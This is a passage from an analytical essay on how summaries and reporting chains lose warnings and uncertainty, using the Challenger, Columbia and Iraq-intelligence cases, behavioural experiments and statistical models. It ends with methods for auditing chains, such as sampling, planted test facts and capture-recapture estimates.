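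The engineers gave their briefing on 24 January. Later that morning, Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight, described the results to the mission's managers. He said that the analysis didn't predict a burn-through, but that there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated this as no safety problem for the flight, only possible repairs after landing. McCormack had left out the comparison of 1,920 with 3, and Ham left out the uncertainty as well. The managers continued the mission as planned.

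In the Board's report, Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, criticised the slide for putting its reassuring title first and its most important number last. He also pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to a 640-fold difference. The Board agreed that a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and it criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers.

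The design researcher Don Norman replied to Tufte's wider campaign against such slides with *In Defense of PowerPoint* (2004), in which he blamed people who give bad presentations, not the software. That seems right, if incomplete, since a writer can also bury a number in the last line of a typed memo.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that a better slide would have saved Columbia. Ham's meeting relied on McCormack's spoken account, so the slide would have had to change what he said. The slide was also about tiles, but the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels. When investigators fired a similar piece of foam at such a panel in July 2003, it made a hole about 16 inches across. A clear slide would have raised a justified doubt, but about the wrong part of the wing. Engineers had tried to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but the managers didn't pursue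 the request, so the raw record never showed the damage.

### Iraq's weapons and the 45 minutes

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the British and American governments claimed that it had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards. One of the best-known British claims was that Iraq could have such weapons ready in 45 minutes. Readers can trace this claim from its source using the Butler review, an official inquiry that reported in July 2004, and earlier British inquiries.

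| Report | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Intelligence report, 30 August 2002 | An Iraqi officer's claim, relayed by another source, that units could have munitions ready to fire within 45 minutes. It didn't specify which munitions, or where they would come from |
| Joint Intelligence Committee assessment, 9 September | Munitions could be with military units and ready for firing within 45 minutes |
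| Government's public dossier, 24 September | Some weapons of mass destruction could be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them |
| *The Sun*, 25 September | "Brits 45 mins from doom" |

Intelligence officials believed the claim was about battlefield munitions, such as shells. Neither the assessment nor the dossier included this, so newspapers could suggest that British bases in Cyprus were within reach. The prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament in February 2004 that he hadn't known it when MPs voted for war in March 2003. The Butler review concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, should not have used the claim without stating what it was believed to refer to. MPs had many other arguments to consider, so nobody can tell how many votes the omission changed.

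The review also found that the dossier more generally left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence, such as the 9 September assessment's warning that intelligence "remains limited". In his foreword, Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The assessments didn't support that degree of certainty, so his statement was a distortion, whereas the 45-minute claim had lost its context.

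In July 2004, the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a similar loss, which it called "layering". Analysts had built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainties. Suppose a judgement is 80% likely to be right, a second is 80% likely if the first is right, and a third is 80% likely if both are. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51%. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will put that chance at 80%.

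Repetition can also create false certainty. The American claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons relied heavily on a single defector, code-named Curveball, whose interviews produced about a hundred reports. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures* (McKee, 2008) explains the statistical mistake with a decision-maker who acts only if a signal is clearly above a threshold. More independent observations narrow the margin of error until the signal passes the test. If an office copies four observations 25 times each and treats them as 100 independent ones, the margin looks five times narrower than it is.

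McKee mainly argues that such failures start with senior officials, who decide which threats deserve money and attention. Analysts who want promotion then have reason to collect and interpret data in ways that fit the officials' theory. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements, and the Butler review found no deliberate distortion. Those findings are consistent with McKee's argument, because the incentives he describes would work without any threats. But his argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how strongly these incentives affected analysts in this case.

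### The losses compared

| Case | Omission | Aggregation | Absorbed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The effect of cold, and the engineers' objection | Measurements of damage became "within experience base" | A disputed judgement became "resolved" |
| Columbia | The 640-fold gap between foam and test | Little | An uncertain estimate became "no safety problem" |
| Iraq (45 minutes) | The belief that the weapons were for the battlefield | None | Limited intelligence became "beyond doubt" |

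Aggregation hid the bad depot in the invented railway. Of the three failures, it played a large part only in Challenger, and there only in the reviews of earlier flights. In all three, someone in the middle of the chain had heard the doubts and passed on a conclusion without them. The final reader then got a status such as "resolved" or "safe", and had little reason to ask for more.

### Warnings that came to nothing

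These cases can't show how often summaries fail, because investigators chose them for their outcomes. The night before the Challenger launch, managers made a similar mistake by looking only at flights with damaged O-rings, when they also needed to look at flights without damage. Anyone judging a reporting chain also needs to look at the days when people left out a warning and nothing happened.

A hypothetical example shows how looking only at disasters can mislead. Suppose engineers notice 100 faults, each of which will cause a disaster unless it is fixed, and the people at the top fix every fault they hear about. If the chain passes on 90 of the warnings, there are ten disasters. If it passes on only ten, there are 90. In both cases investigators find a dropped warning behind every disaster, so that finding can't show whether the chain is good or terrible.

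Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. Mulloy was dealing with many problems, and no commission has ever examined most of them. Several officials testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' objection. They may well have been right, but they testified after seven people had died, and in 1985 headquarters had heard a detailed account of O-ring damage and continued the flights.

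Some dropped warnings in the shuttle records had no consequences. According to the Commission's appendix, there were at least eight flights on which heat damaged or marked O-rings but nobody mentioned the problem at the headquarters review for the next launch. Every one of those next flights returned safely except the last, Challenger's. These flights are too few to estimate a rate, and they differed in temperature, but they show that leaving a problem out of a review usually did no harm.

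Another warning became weaker as people relayed it on the morning of the Challenger launch. Rocco Petrone, an executive at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. He told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them told the launch meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich recalled hearing that the ice added a small risk and that Rockwell had not insisted on a delay. The Commission determined that ice did not cause the accident, so if the O-rings had held, probably nobody outside NASA and Rockwell would have heard about Petrone's warning.

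## Why the reader of a summary does not notice what is missing

Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore approved the Challenger launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had objected, and little in the reports they received gave them a reason to ask. Psychologists have found that readers make too little allowance for facts they haven't seen, though practice can partly correct this. Economists have calculated that even a perfectly rational reader would miss some of what a summary leaves out.

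### Half the arguments

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay put and hope for rain. A control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read a version with the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side. Nobody told them that a longer version existed.

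On average, people who read only half the arguments rated their information as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. Yet their advice depended heavily on which arguments they had read. About 88% of those who saw only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who saw only the case for staying separate. Each group expected more than 60% of other people to agree with them.

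The people with half the arguments were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 against 65 for the control group. Gehlbach and colleagues had not listed this comparison among their predictions, so the result needs to be replicated. The higher confidence could come from seeing fewer arguments or from seeing arguments that all pointed the same way. The experiment can't separate the two because every short version was one-sided.

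The adequacy score also has a weakness. Only one of its five ratings was about the quantity of information. The others covered relevance, importance, believability and trustworthiness, and three arguments can rate as highly as six on those. But when the researchers asked people directly whether they understood enough of the key details to decide well, the groups again gave similar answers, around two-thirds of the way up the scale.

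Gehlbach and colleagues expected some readers to find the result trivial because the participants couldn't know what they lacked, but they reply that people outside the laboratory often can't either. But the one-sidedness of the page was itself a clue. If a writer picks three arguments at random from six that are evenly split, all three will favour the same side only 10% of the time. A one-sided page therefore suggests that either the case is one-sided or the writer chose what to include. Judging by their confidence, most participants didn't give the second possibility much weight.

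Gehlbach and colleagues gave the missing arguments to half of the people who had read a short version. They predicted that these people would stick to their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did. But enough switched that 52% of the group now favoured merging, close to the control group's 55%, and their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. The researchers suspect that people changed their minds easily because nobody had a prior opinion about an invented school. In an earlier experiment on capital punishment, where people had strong opinions, contrary evidence had not brought the two sides together. A manager who has defended a lathe for years may be more like the people in that experiment.

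People who had not seen a second article rated their curiosity about one at 70 out of 100, so they would probably have read it if someone had offered it, even though they felt able to decide without it. Language models make a similar mistake when they answer from an inadequate summary, but a director can at least be curious about a document once she knows it exists.

### Branches cut from a fault tree

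A reader may do better when told that the page is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that in their study sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a version with only three named branches and the same catch-all, and the instructions said that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

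A student who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share of failures into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that for one short tree this category should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 failures in 100, but it only doubled. The remaining figures in the table are calculated.

| Branch | Full tree | Short tree, with full allowance | Short tree, as students answered |
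|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 53 | 53 | About 84 |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 39 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | About 16 |

The students made only about a fifth of the necessary increase. They attributed most of the failures from the missing causes to the causes they could still see, so a director using such a tree would spend too much on batteries. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, so a list with fewer causes can make the overall danger look smaller.

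Slovic and colleagues may be too harsh in describing professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. By one account, the mechanics raised the catch-all by about half as much as they should have, which is clearly better than a fifth. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely. The director who once ran a depot has an advantage, but she can't count on noticing every gap.

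The error has at least three possible causes, which Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested against one another in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

- *Availability* means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The ignition system doesn't come to mind unless the page mentions it.
- *Ambiguity* arises when a cause could belong to more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could count as a starting problem, but a reader who sees no such branch may put it under "battery" and not under "other".
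- *Credibility* means that the reader trusts whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes, and so takes anything unlisted to be minor.

Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. They also had people come up with causes and, separately, sort causes into branches. They found that availability was a broad source of error and that ambiguity added to the error, but they could trace none of it to credibility.

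That result affects which remedy to choose. If credibility were to blame, a warning that the list was incomplete should help a good deal. If the missing causes don't come to mind, the reader needs names or examples, which such a warning doesn't supply. Clearer definitions of the branches would help with ambiguity. A clerk could give the reader both examples and a definition by changing only the "other" line on a depot's defect report, adding the two most common entries and saying what belongs there.

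The same bias appears with newspapers, a summary that most people read. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of the deaths that two American newspapers reported in alternate months of a year. Diseases killed about 15 times as many people as accidents did, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. People judged that the two caused about the same number of deaths. Their estimates followed the newspapers' coverage closely even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the error, because editors may also print what readers already care about.

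*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of when shoppers notice that a product description lacks something important. Knowing the product helps, as does an explicit cue. Experts do well partly because they settle their criteria beforehand and can check the description against them. In the paper's own first experiment, students put in a good mood were more cautious about a pen with an incomplete description, but a sample of 39 students is too small to justify relying on a board's mood. Checking a summary against criteria set beforehand is more practical, though it can't reveal the omission of something the reader never thought to include in her criteria.

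### Silence as bad news

A reader who knows that a particular fact exists can sometimes infer it from the writer's failure to mention it. Suppose each depot has a safety certificate with a grade from 1 (worst) to 5, and all five grades are equally common. A manager can show the board his certificate or leave it out, but he can't forge it. He wants the board to guess as high a grade as possible, and the board wants to guess correctly.

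Suppose the board at first guesses 3, the average, for any depot that shows nothing. Managers with a 4 or a 5 will then show their certificates. The remaining depots have grades 1 to 3, so the board should lower its guess to 2. Managers with a 3 now do better by showing theirs. The board's guess falls to 1.5 and managers with a 2 show theirs, which leaves only managers with a 1, who have nothing to gain by doing so. A rational board will therefore treat silence as a 1 from the start. Economists call this argument unravelling. Unlike the manager in the earlier repair budget case, who could claim any figure he liked, a manager here can withhold his grade but not misstate it.

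In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play nearly the same game for money. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. The other guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

Players almost always revealed the highest numbers, as the theory predicts, but some hid middling ones. This benefited them, because the guessers weren't sceptical enough and guessed too high when no number was shown. The players who hid their numbers had predicted this correctly on average. In an earlier version of the paper (2015, revised in 2018), the researchers also estimated how naive each guesser was. They found that most allowed for the other player's motives either almost fully or hardly at all, so an average level of scepticism would describe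 few of them well.

People from the same population were shrewd about hiding information but naive about what others might be hiding, and this was true overall even when players took turns in both roles. A director who has written flattering depot reports will therefore not necessarily read one sceptically.

Repeated play helped when each guesser was told the hidden number straight away. Mistakes became less common, and players with something to hide eventually revealed all but the worst numbers. Learning was much slower when the feedback was delayed or gave only overall results. When players also stayed in one role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Boards are usually closer to these slower versions. Suppose a board reads four reports a year, each with one omission, and eventually learns of one omission in ten. It will get one lesson every two and a half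 years, probably long after it made the decision based on that report.

Unravelling also requires the board to know that the manager has the fact. Suppose one depot in five has no certificate yet, for innocent reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and the board can't tell which. If managers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the average grade among the silent depots is

(0.2 × 3 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 2)/(0.2 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 2.08.

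A manager with a 2 now does slightly better by keeping quiet, so the unravelling stops there, and even a perfectly rational board can no longer tell a bad depot from one with nothing to report.

Long chains make innocent silence more common, because a fact lost at one layer is unknown to everyone above it. Aldrich had never heard of the engineers' objection, so he wasn't concealing it from Moore, and Moore could not have explained the gap by examining Aldrich's motives. The players in the laboratory also knew there was exactly one hidden number, an advantage neither man had. A board page omits thousands of facts, and the board can't treat every omission as bad news.

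### Many chains and known errors

Suppose that nobody hides anything and that the reader calculates perfectly. She wants to know whether a model of lathe used throughout the railway has a design fault. Each depot examines its own lathe and sends "faulty" or "sound" up a separate chain. Each layer flips the finding 10% of the time, so after T layers a report is right with probability X = (1 + 0.8ᵀ)/2, as in the earlier chain of flipped findings.

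After several layers, one such report is weak evidence, but many can be strong. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2019), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, work out how many the reader needs. Among n reports, the share that is right varies around X with a standard deviation of √(X(1 − X)/n). For X to lie at least k standard deviations above one half, the number of reports must satisfy

n ≥ 4k²X(1 − X)/0.8²ᵀ.

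With k = 3, the majority of the reports misleads her only about once in 700 times.

| Layers | Chance that one report is right | Chains needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 45 |
| 10 | 55% | 772 |
| 20 | 50.6% | About 67,700 |

The railway's 50 depots are enough with four layers but far too few with ten. If each layer also loses some reports altogether, passing on only a share p of those it receives, the reader has to divide the required number of chains by pᵀ. With 10% lost at each layer, four layers require 68 chains.

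As chains grow longer, the number of chains the reader needs has a sharp threshold, which for large T grows in proportion to 1/(pᵀ × 0.8²ᵀ). Her belief settles on the truth if the number of chains grows faster than this, and stays where it started if the number grows more slowly.

Jackson and colleagues apply this to reports rising through a firm. If each layer flips 10% of reports and loses none, each added layer multiplies the number of sources needed by 1/0.64, or about 1.56. But each added layer also multiplies the number of sources at the bottom by the number of subordinates each manager has. If managers have two or more subordinates on average, the number of sources grows faster than the number needed, and a deeper hierarchy is better informed about this one question.

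This encouraging result depends on conditions that few reporting chains meet. Every manager has to pass on each report separately instead of combining them in a summary, the depots have to observe the same fact independently, and the reader has to know the error rates.

### Many chains and slightly uncertain errors

The last condition turns out to be critical. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2023), in *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning*, let the errors lean one way. Let a be the chance that a layer turns "sound" into "faulty", b the chance that it turns "faulty" into "sound", and M = 1 − a − b. If reports passed through endless layers, the share reading "faulty" would settle at π = a/(a + b), whatever the truth about the lathe. This share depends only on the clerks' errors. After T layers, the truth still shifts it a little:

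- if the lathe is faulty, the share reading "faulty" is π + (1 − π)Mᵀ
- if the lathe is sound, the share is π − πMᵀ

The two differ by Mᵀ, which shrinks with every layer. When a and b are both 10%, the difference is 41 percentage points after four layers and 1.2 after twenty.

Suppose the reader has so many chains of twenty layers that chance no longer matters, and 50.6% of the reports read "faulty". If she knows that both error rates are exactly 10%, she can be sure the lathe is faulty, because a sound lathe would give 49.4%. But a sound lathe would also give 50.6% if each layer changed "sound" to "faulty" 10.23% of the time and "faulty" to "sound" 9.77% of the time. Unless she can rule out a difference that small, both explanations fit what she sees. A million more reports would only confirm the 50.6%. Economists call it an identification failure when different combinations of causes produce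 exactly the same data.

How much she can learn depends on how precisely she knows the lean. Suppose she knows that a and b add up to 20%, but all she knows about a itself is that it is equally likely to be any value in a certain range. She learns the truth if only one state of the lathe could have produced the share she sees. If either state could have produced it, the share fits both equally well and she learns nothing. The table gives the chance that she learns the truth from an unlimited number of chains.

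| Layers | a between 9% and 11% | a between 5% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 53% |
| 10 | 100% | 24% |
| 15 | 36% | 7% |
| 20 | 12% | 2% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.2% |

Jackson and colleagues prove more generally that if the reader is even slightly uncertain about the ratio of the two error rates, and her belief is spread smoothly over a range of ratios, what she learns shrinks towards nothing as the chains get longer, however many chains there are.

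The theorem is about very long chains. The first row of the table shows that someone reading a four-layer report can still find out the truth if errors are moderate and there are enough independent sources. But higher error rates cause the same problem in much shorter chains. Four layers that each flip 25% of findings leave a difference of about 6 percentage points between the two states, roughly the same as twelve layers that each flip 10%.

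The result also depends on the reader not knowing which error is more likely. If she knows that "sound" and "faulty" are equally likely to be flipped, the majority is more often right than wrong at any flip rate below one half, even if she doesn't know the rate. In their 2019 draft, Jackson and colleagues assumed equal errors and concluded that uncertainty about the rate would still permit some learning. In that draft, a few biased people blocked learning by passing on the message they preferred, whatever they had heard. The 2023 draft shows that ordinary errors can also block learning when the reader is unsure which error is more likely.

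The lean must also be the same across chains. If each clerk had her own lean and the reader knew the average, the differences between clerks would cancel out over many reports. But clerks who use the same form, had the same training or want to please the same board are likely to lean the same way, so their leans don't cancel. Adding a fifty-first depot to such a system improves the average only slightly, while removing a layer improves every report.

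Finally, the reader usually can't compare reports that have passed through different numbers of layers. If she could compare three-layer reports with four-layer ones, she could see what a layer does and estimate its errors. But she would need to know which were which, and most board pages don't show how many times someone has rewritten a figure.

### Counting reports instead of reading them

The number of reports that arrive can be informative too. If clerks are more likely to forward a report of a fault than an all-clear, receiving many reports suggests a fault, even when each one is unreliable. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a research topic that many people are studying but few have announced results on. If significant results are easier to publish, a colleague can infer that most results were insignificant.

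The number of reports that arrive remains useful evidence over longer chains than the content of any single report does, because a difference in forwarding at the first layer affects how many reports ever arrive. But uncertainty about the lean eventually makes this evidence unreliable too. When a report changes from "faulty" to "sound" on the way, its chance of being forwarded also changes, so a slight error about the lean alters the number the reader should expect by far more than the state of the lathe does. She may also not know how many reports were sent, in which case she can't tell whether twelve is a lot or very few.

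The 2023 model explains some disagreements between levels of an organisation without assuming that anyone is at fault. A regional engineer two layers from the depots and a director ten layers away could begin with the same beliefs, draw on the same depots and both reason perfectly. The engineer may still end up sure that the lathe is faulty while the director has hardly changed her mind, because the reports that reached her are weaker evidence. If she treats the disagreement as one between equally well-informed people, she wastes the engineer's better evidence.

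Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, find that limiting how many times people on a network can relay a message raises the share of true messages among those received. Fewer messages arrive, but a larger share of them have been relayed only a few times. The result concerns messaging platforms, but it fits the railway, where a director gains more from a few calls to depots than from another hundred reports passed through ten layers.

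### Where feedback helps

Feedback can correct a reader's habits if she sees the truth soon after judging the summary. The guessing game shows that this works for how readers interpret silence, and something similar should work for the catch-all category in a fault tree. A railway that records the cause of every failure can tell its directors that 40% of last year's failures had causes that were not on their list. The directors would then know what share to assign to "other" next time without having to imagine each cause.

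Records like these are useful only for causes that occur often. A year of records can miss a rare cause, just as a year of trading data can miss a bank's worst losses. The directors could therefore have perfect feedback on every failure that year and still underestimate the rare cause.

Feedback can also fix the lathe reader's problem, if someone checks enough lathes and compares the results with the reports. She doesn't need each layer's error rate, only how often a sound lathe is reported as "faulty" at the top. To measure that precisely enough to distinguish the two states, she would need about 54 checked cases with four layers, 780 with ten and 68,000 with twenty. The checks have to cover reports that went through the same offices in the normal way, since clerks who know which reports someone will check may handle them differently.

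Readers who judge summaries only by results can wrongly conclude that the summaries are adequate. In the shuttle programme, most flights whose reviews had left out O-ring damage came back safely, so each safe return gave managers a reason to think the reviews were good enough. They learned promptly and accurately whether the shuttle had survived, but got no feedback on what the reviews had omitted. Similarly, a board that hears only whether trains ran on time gets no feedback on what its reports leave out.

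Practice does not help a reader notice omissions that never come to light. If an inspector's remark about a lathe is dropped and the wheels happen to hold, the directors have nothing to compare with the page they read. If a wheel does break, the explanation would reach them through the same offices. The manager who bought the lathe may write that explanation and blame "normal wear", which would seem to confirm that the original page was complete.

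## How to test a chain for what it loses

Anyone with access to the raw records can measure what a chain loses without waiting for an accident. The easiest way is to read a sample of the records and check whether their contents appear in the summary. Planting a known fact usually takes more work, having two people summarise the same material takes more still, and checking every item in the source takes the most.

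### Reading a sample of records

The checker draws notes at random, writes down what in each note matters to the decision, and only then looks for it in the summary. If she read the summary first, she might look only for what it contains. She can also follow each fact from layer to layer to see where it disappears. Another test is to compare the decisions people make from the records with those they make from the summary, as researchers have done with company filings.

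If a share p of the records has lost a fact, the chance that n records include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For an omission that affects 5% of records, that is 59 records. The table gives the numbers for the railway's 10,000 weekly notes.

| Notes affected, out of 10,000 | Notes to read for a 95% chance of catching one |
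|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 20 | 1,390 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Finding rare losses by sampling therefore requires checking many notes. Even if a sample of 59 notes has no omissions, nearly 500 of the 10,000 could still have them.

Those numbers apply when the checker draws each note separately. Suppose the 20 affected notes all mention the same lathe and come from one depot. If the checker saves travel by visiting only seven of the 50 depots and reading all 200 notes at each, she reads 1,400 notes but has only a 14% chance of visiting the right depot. If she instead reads 28 notes from each of the 50 depots, she reads the same number and has a 96% chance of finding an affected note.

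Checkers make mistakes too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the effect:

measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Here θ is the true share of records with an omission, r is the share of real omissions the checker notices, and f is the share of sound records she wrongly flags. If θ is 1%, r is 90% and f is 2%, she will flag 2.9% of the records, almost three times the true share. Someone who knows r and f can solve the equation for θ. But r and f have to be the rates for the records in the sample, and a checker may do worse on important records than on the convenient ones used to measure her accuracy.

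A language model can do the comparison cheaply, but its r may be very low. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data taken from documents and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four passages of unrelated text. It missed all 40 cells with swapped contents, and cited page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct.

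### Planting a known fact

The researchers could measure the model's errors because they knew where the errors were. Someone outside a chain can test the whole chain the same way, by entering a fact at the bottom and checking each layer's output for it. This makes rare facts much easier to study, because a tester can write 20 urgent warnings to follow instead of searching thousands of notes for them.

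Suppose the railway's rules require every urgent warning to reach the board. Of 20 planted warnings, 16 reach the depot sheets, 12 reach the regional table and three reach the dashboard. The layers pass on 80%, 75% and 25% of the warnings they receive. The dashboard has the lowest rate, but it received only 12 warnings, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The tester would need to plant more warnings before blaming the analyst.

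The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has mixed planted cases with its real work since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff, who are separate from the analysts, disguise these cases by inventing a suspect, an address and an offence. For a drink-driving case, they put blood with a known alcohol level into an ordinary police kit. By the end of 2018, the staff had submitted 973 cases. The laboratory had completed 901, and analysts had recognised only 51 as tests.

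The disguise matters because people handle samples differently when they know they are being tested. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though it normally analyses a real sample once. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which forensic laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on disguised samples than on declared ones.

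Some of the worst known results come from airport security, where undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past screeners. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) cites officials briefed on the results, who said the screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. If those tests were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 88 to 99%. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said a failure rate of 80% was in the right range for a new round. The official detection rates are classified, so both figures depend on unnamed sources. They also cover only the first layer, where someone has to notice the item before anyone can report it.

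Planted facts can make a chain look better than it is if they are easier to notice than real ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes Harlan Mills's 1972 proposal to plant defects in software to estimate how many real ones remained, and cites the objection that planted defects are much easier to find. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 40 real ones. If they also found 80% of the real defects, there were 50 in total, and 10 remain. But if the real defects were harder to find and they found only half, there were 80 in total, and 40 remain.

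A tester can reduce this error by copying real warnings that the chain lost in the past, including some that were hard to recognise. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* likewise argues that test items must vary in difficulty, because a test that everyone passes can't distinguish good work from bad.

### When staff learn of the test

The airports also show how quickly a secret test can stop being secret. Besides the undercover teams, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had its own airport staff test their colleagues. In *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, analysed more than 15,000 tests by local and headquarters staff. Detection rates at checkpoints were consistently higher in the local tests than in the headquarters tests, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit. GAO's observers saw likely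 reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener explained that the testers always used the same bag.

TSA reported the local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of how well screeners performed. The figure came from thousands of real tests, but readers there had no sign that the screeners often knew about the tests.

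A separate TSA inspection office was more careful. It told an airport's security director about a test only just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, because it had no reliable way to stop the news spreading. It also chose airports at random so it could generalise from the results.

Secrecy raises an ethical problem because the tester deceives people who are trying to do their jobs. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, 12 physicians agreed to be observed without being told the full purpose. When the researchers revealed the deception, three withdrew because of privacy concerns. By contrast, in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), 59 of 64 providers in New Jersey volunteered to receive unannounced visits from actors posing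 as patients.

A railway could do the same by telling staff that tests will happen and what they are for, but not when. Reporting results by layer rather than by name would help, because clerks who fear punishment have a reason to look for the tests. Staff who expect a test may take more care with every note, which benefits the railway, but the results then apply to the chain only while testing continues.

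Planted facts can also harm outsiders. A false report of a crack could take a train out of service or draw engineers away from a real fault, so someone with a list of the planted reports must be able to stop any action based on them in time. The Houston laboratory took a similar precaution with fingerprints, registering volunteers' prints under false names only in a local database and limiting the invented crimes to types for which examiners would not search state or federal databases.

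Too many planted warnings would also make clerks take the real ones less seriously. If a railway adds 20 false warnings a week to 20 real ones, a clerk who knows this can reasonably think that any warning has a 50% chance of being a test.

### Comparing two independent summaries

With a second reader, a tester can estimate omissions without planting anything. Suppose two people read the same notes separately, and each lists the issues the board should hear about. The first lists 20, the second lists 15, and 10 issues are on both lists. The second reader has found half of the first reader's issues. If she also found half of all the issues, the total is twice her 15, or 30. The two lists contain 25 different issues, so about five are on neither list.

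This is the capture–recapture method, which biologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. In symbols,

N = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared items. With lists this short, the true total could easily be anywhere from 25 to about 36, even if the method's assumptions hold. The readers must also keep their lists apart until they have finished, because the overlap means nothing once they have compared notes.

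The method assumes that each reader is equally likely to find an issue whether or not the other finds it. Usually a reader is more likely to find an issue the other finds, because some issues are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see. If there are 100 issues, each reader finds half, and the correlation between their findings is r, they will have 25 + 25r issues in common on average.

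| Correlation r | On both lists | On at least one list | Estimated to be on neither | Actually on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 70 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.54 | 39 | 61 | 3 | 39 |

When two readers share a blind spot, they agree more, so their lists seem more complete even though more is missing. Dividing the work can cause the opposite error. If one reader looks only for mechanical faults and the other only for missing paperwork, their lists will have almost nothing in common, and the estimate of what they missed will be far too high.

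The two positive correlations in the table are the lowest and highest that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found between pairs of AI systems looking for planted errors in astrophysics papers. The 50% detection rate is invented. The paper says these systems differ visibly in what they catch, but even the lowest correlation would make the method miss more than half of the unseen issues.

Readers built on language models can make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. By the paper's calculation, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Running one model twice is riskier still. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a model checking engineering requirements for faults missed nearly all the correctness faults on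 every run. Two such runs would produce similar lists, which would wrongly suggest that little was missing.

Software engineers have tested the method with human readers. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected separately, and compared the estimates with the number of known defects. The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, even the best method was typically off by more than 27%, and they advised against using any method with fewer than four. With four or more, the best methods, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5 to 16%. Some of the known defects were found only later in development, so others may never have been found, and the real shortfall could be larger.

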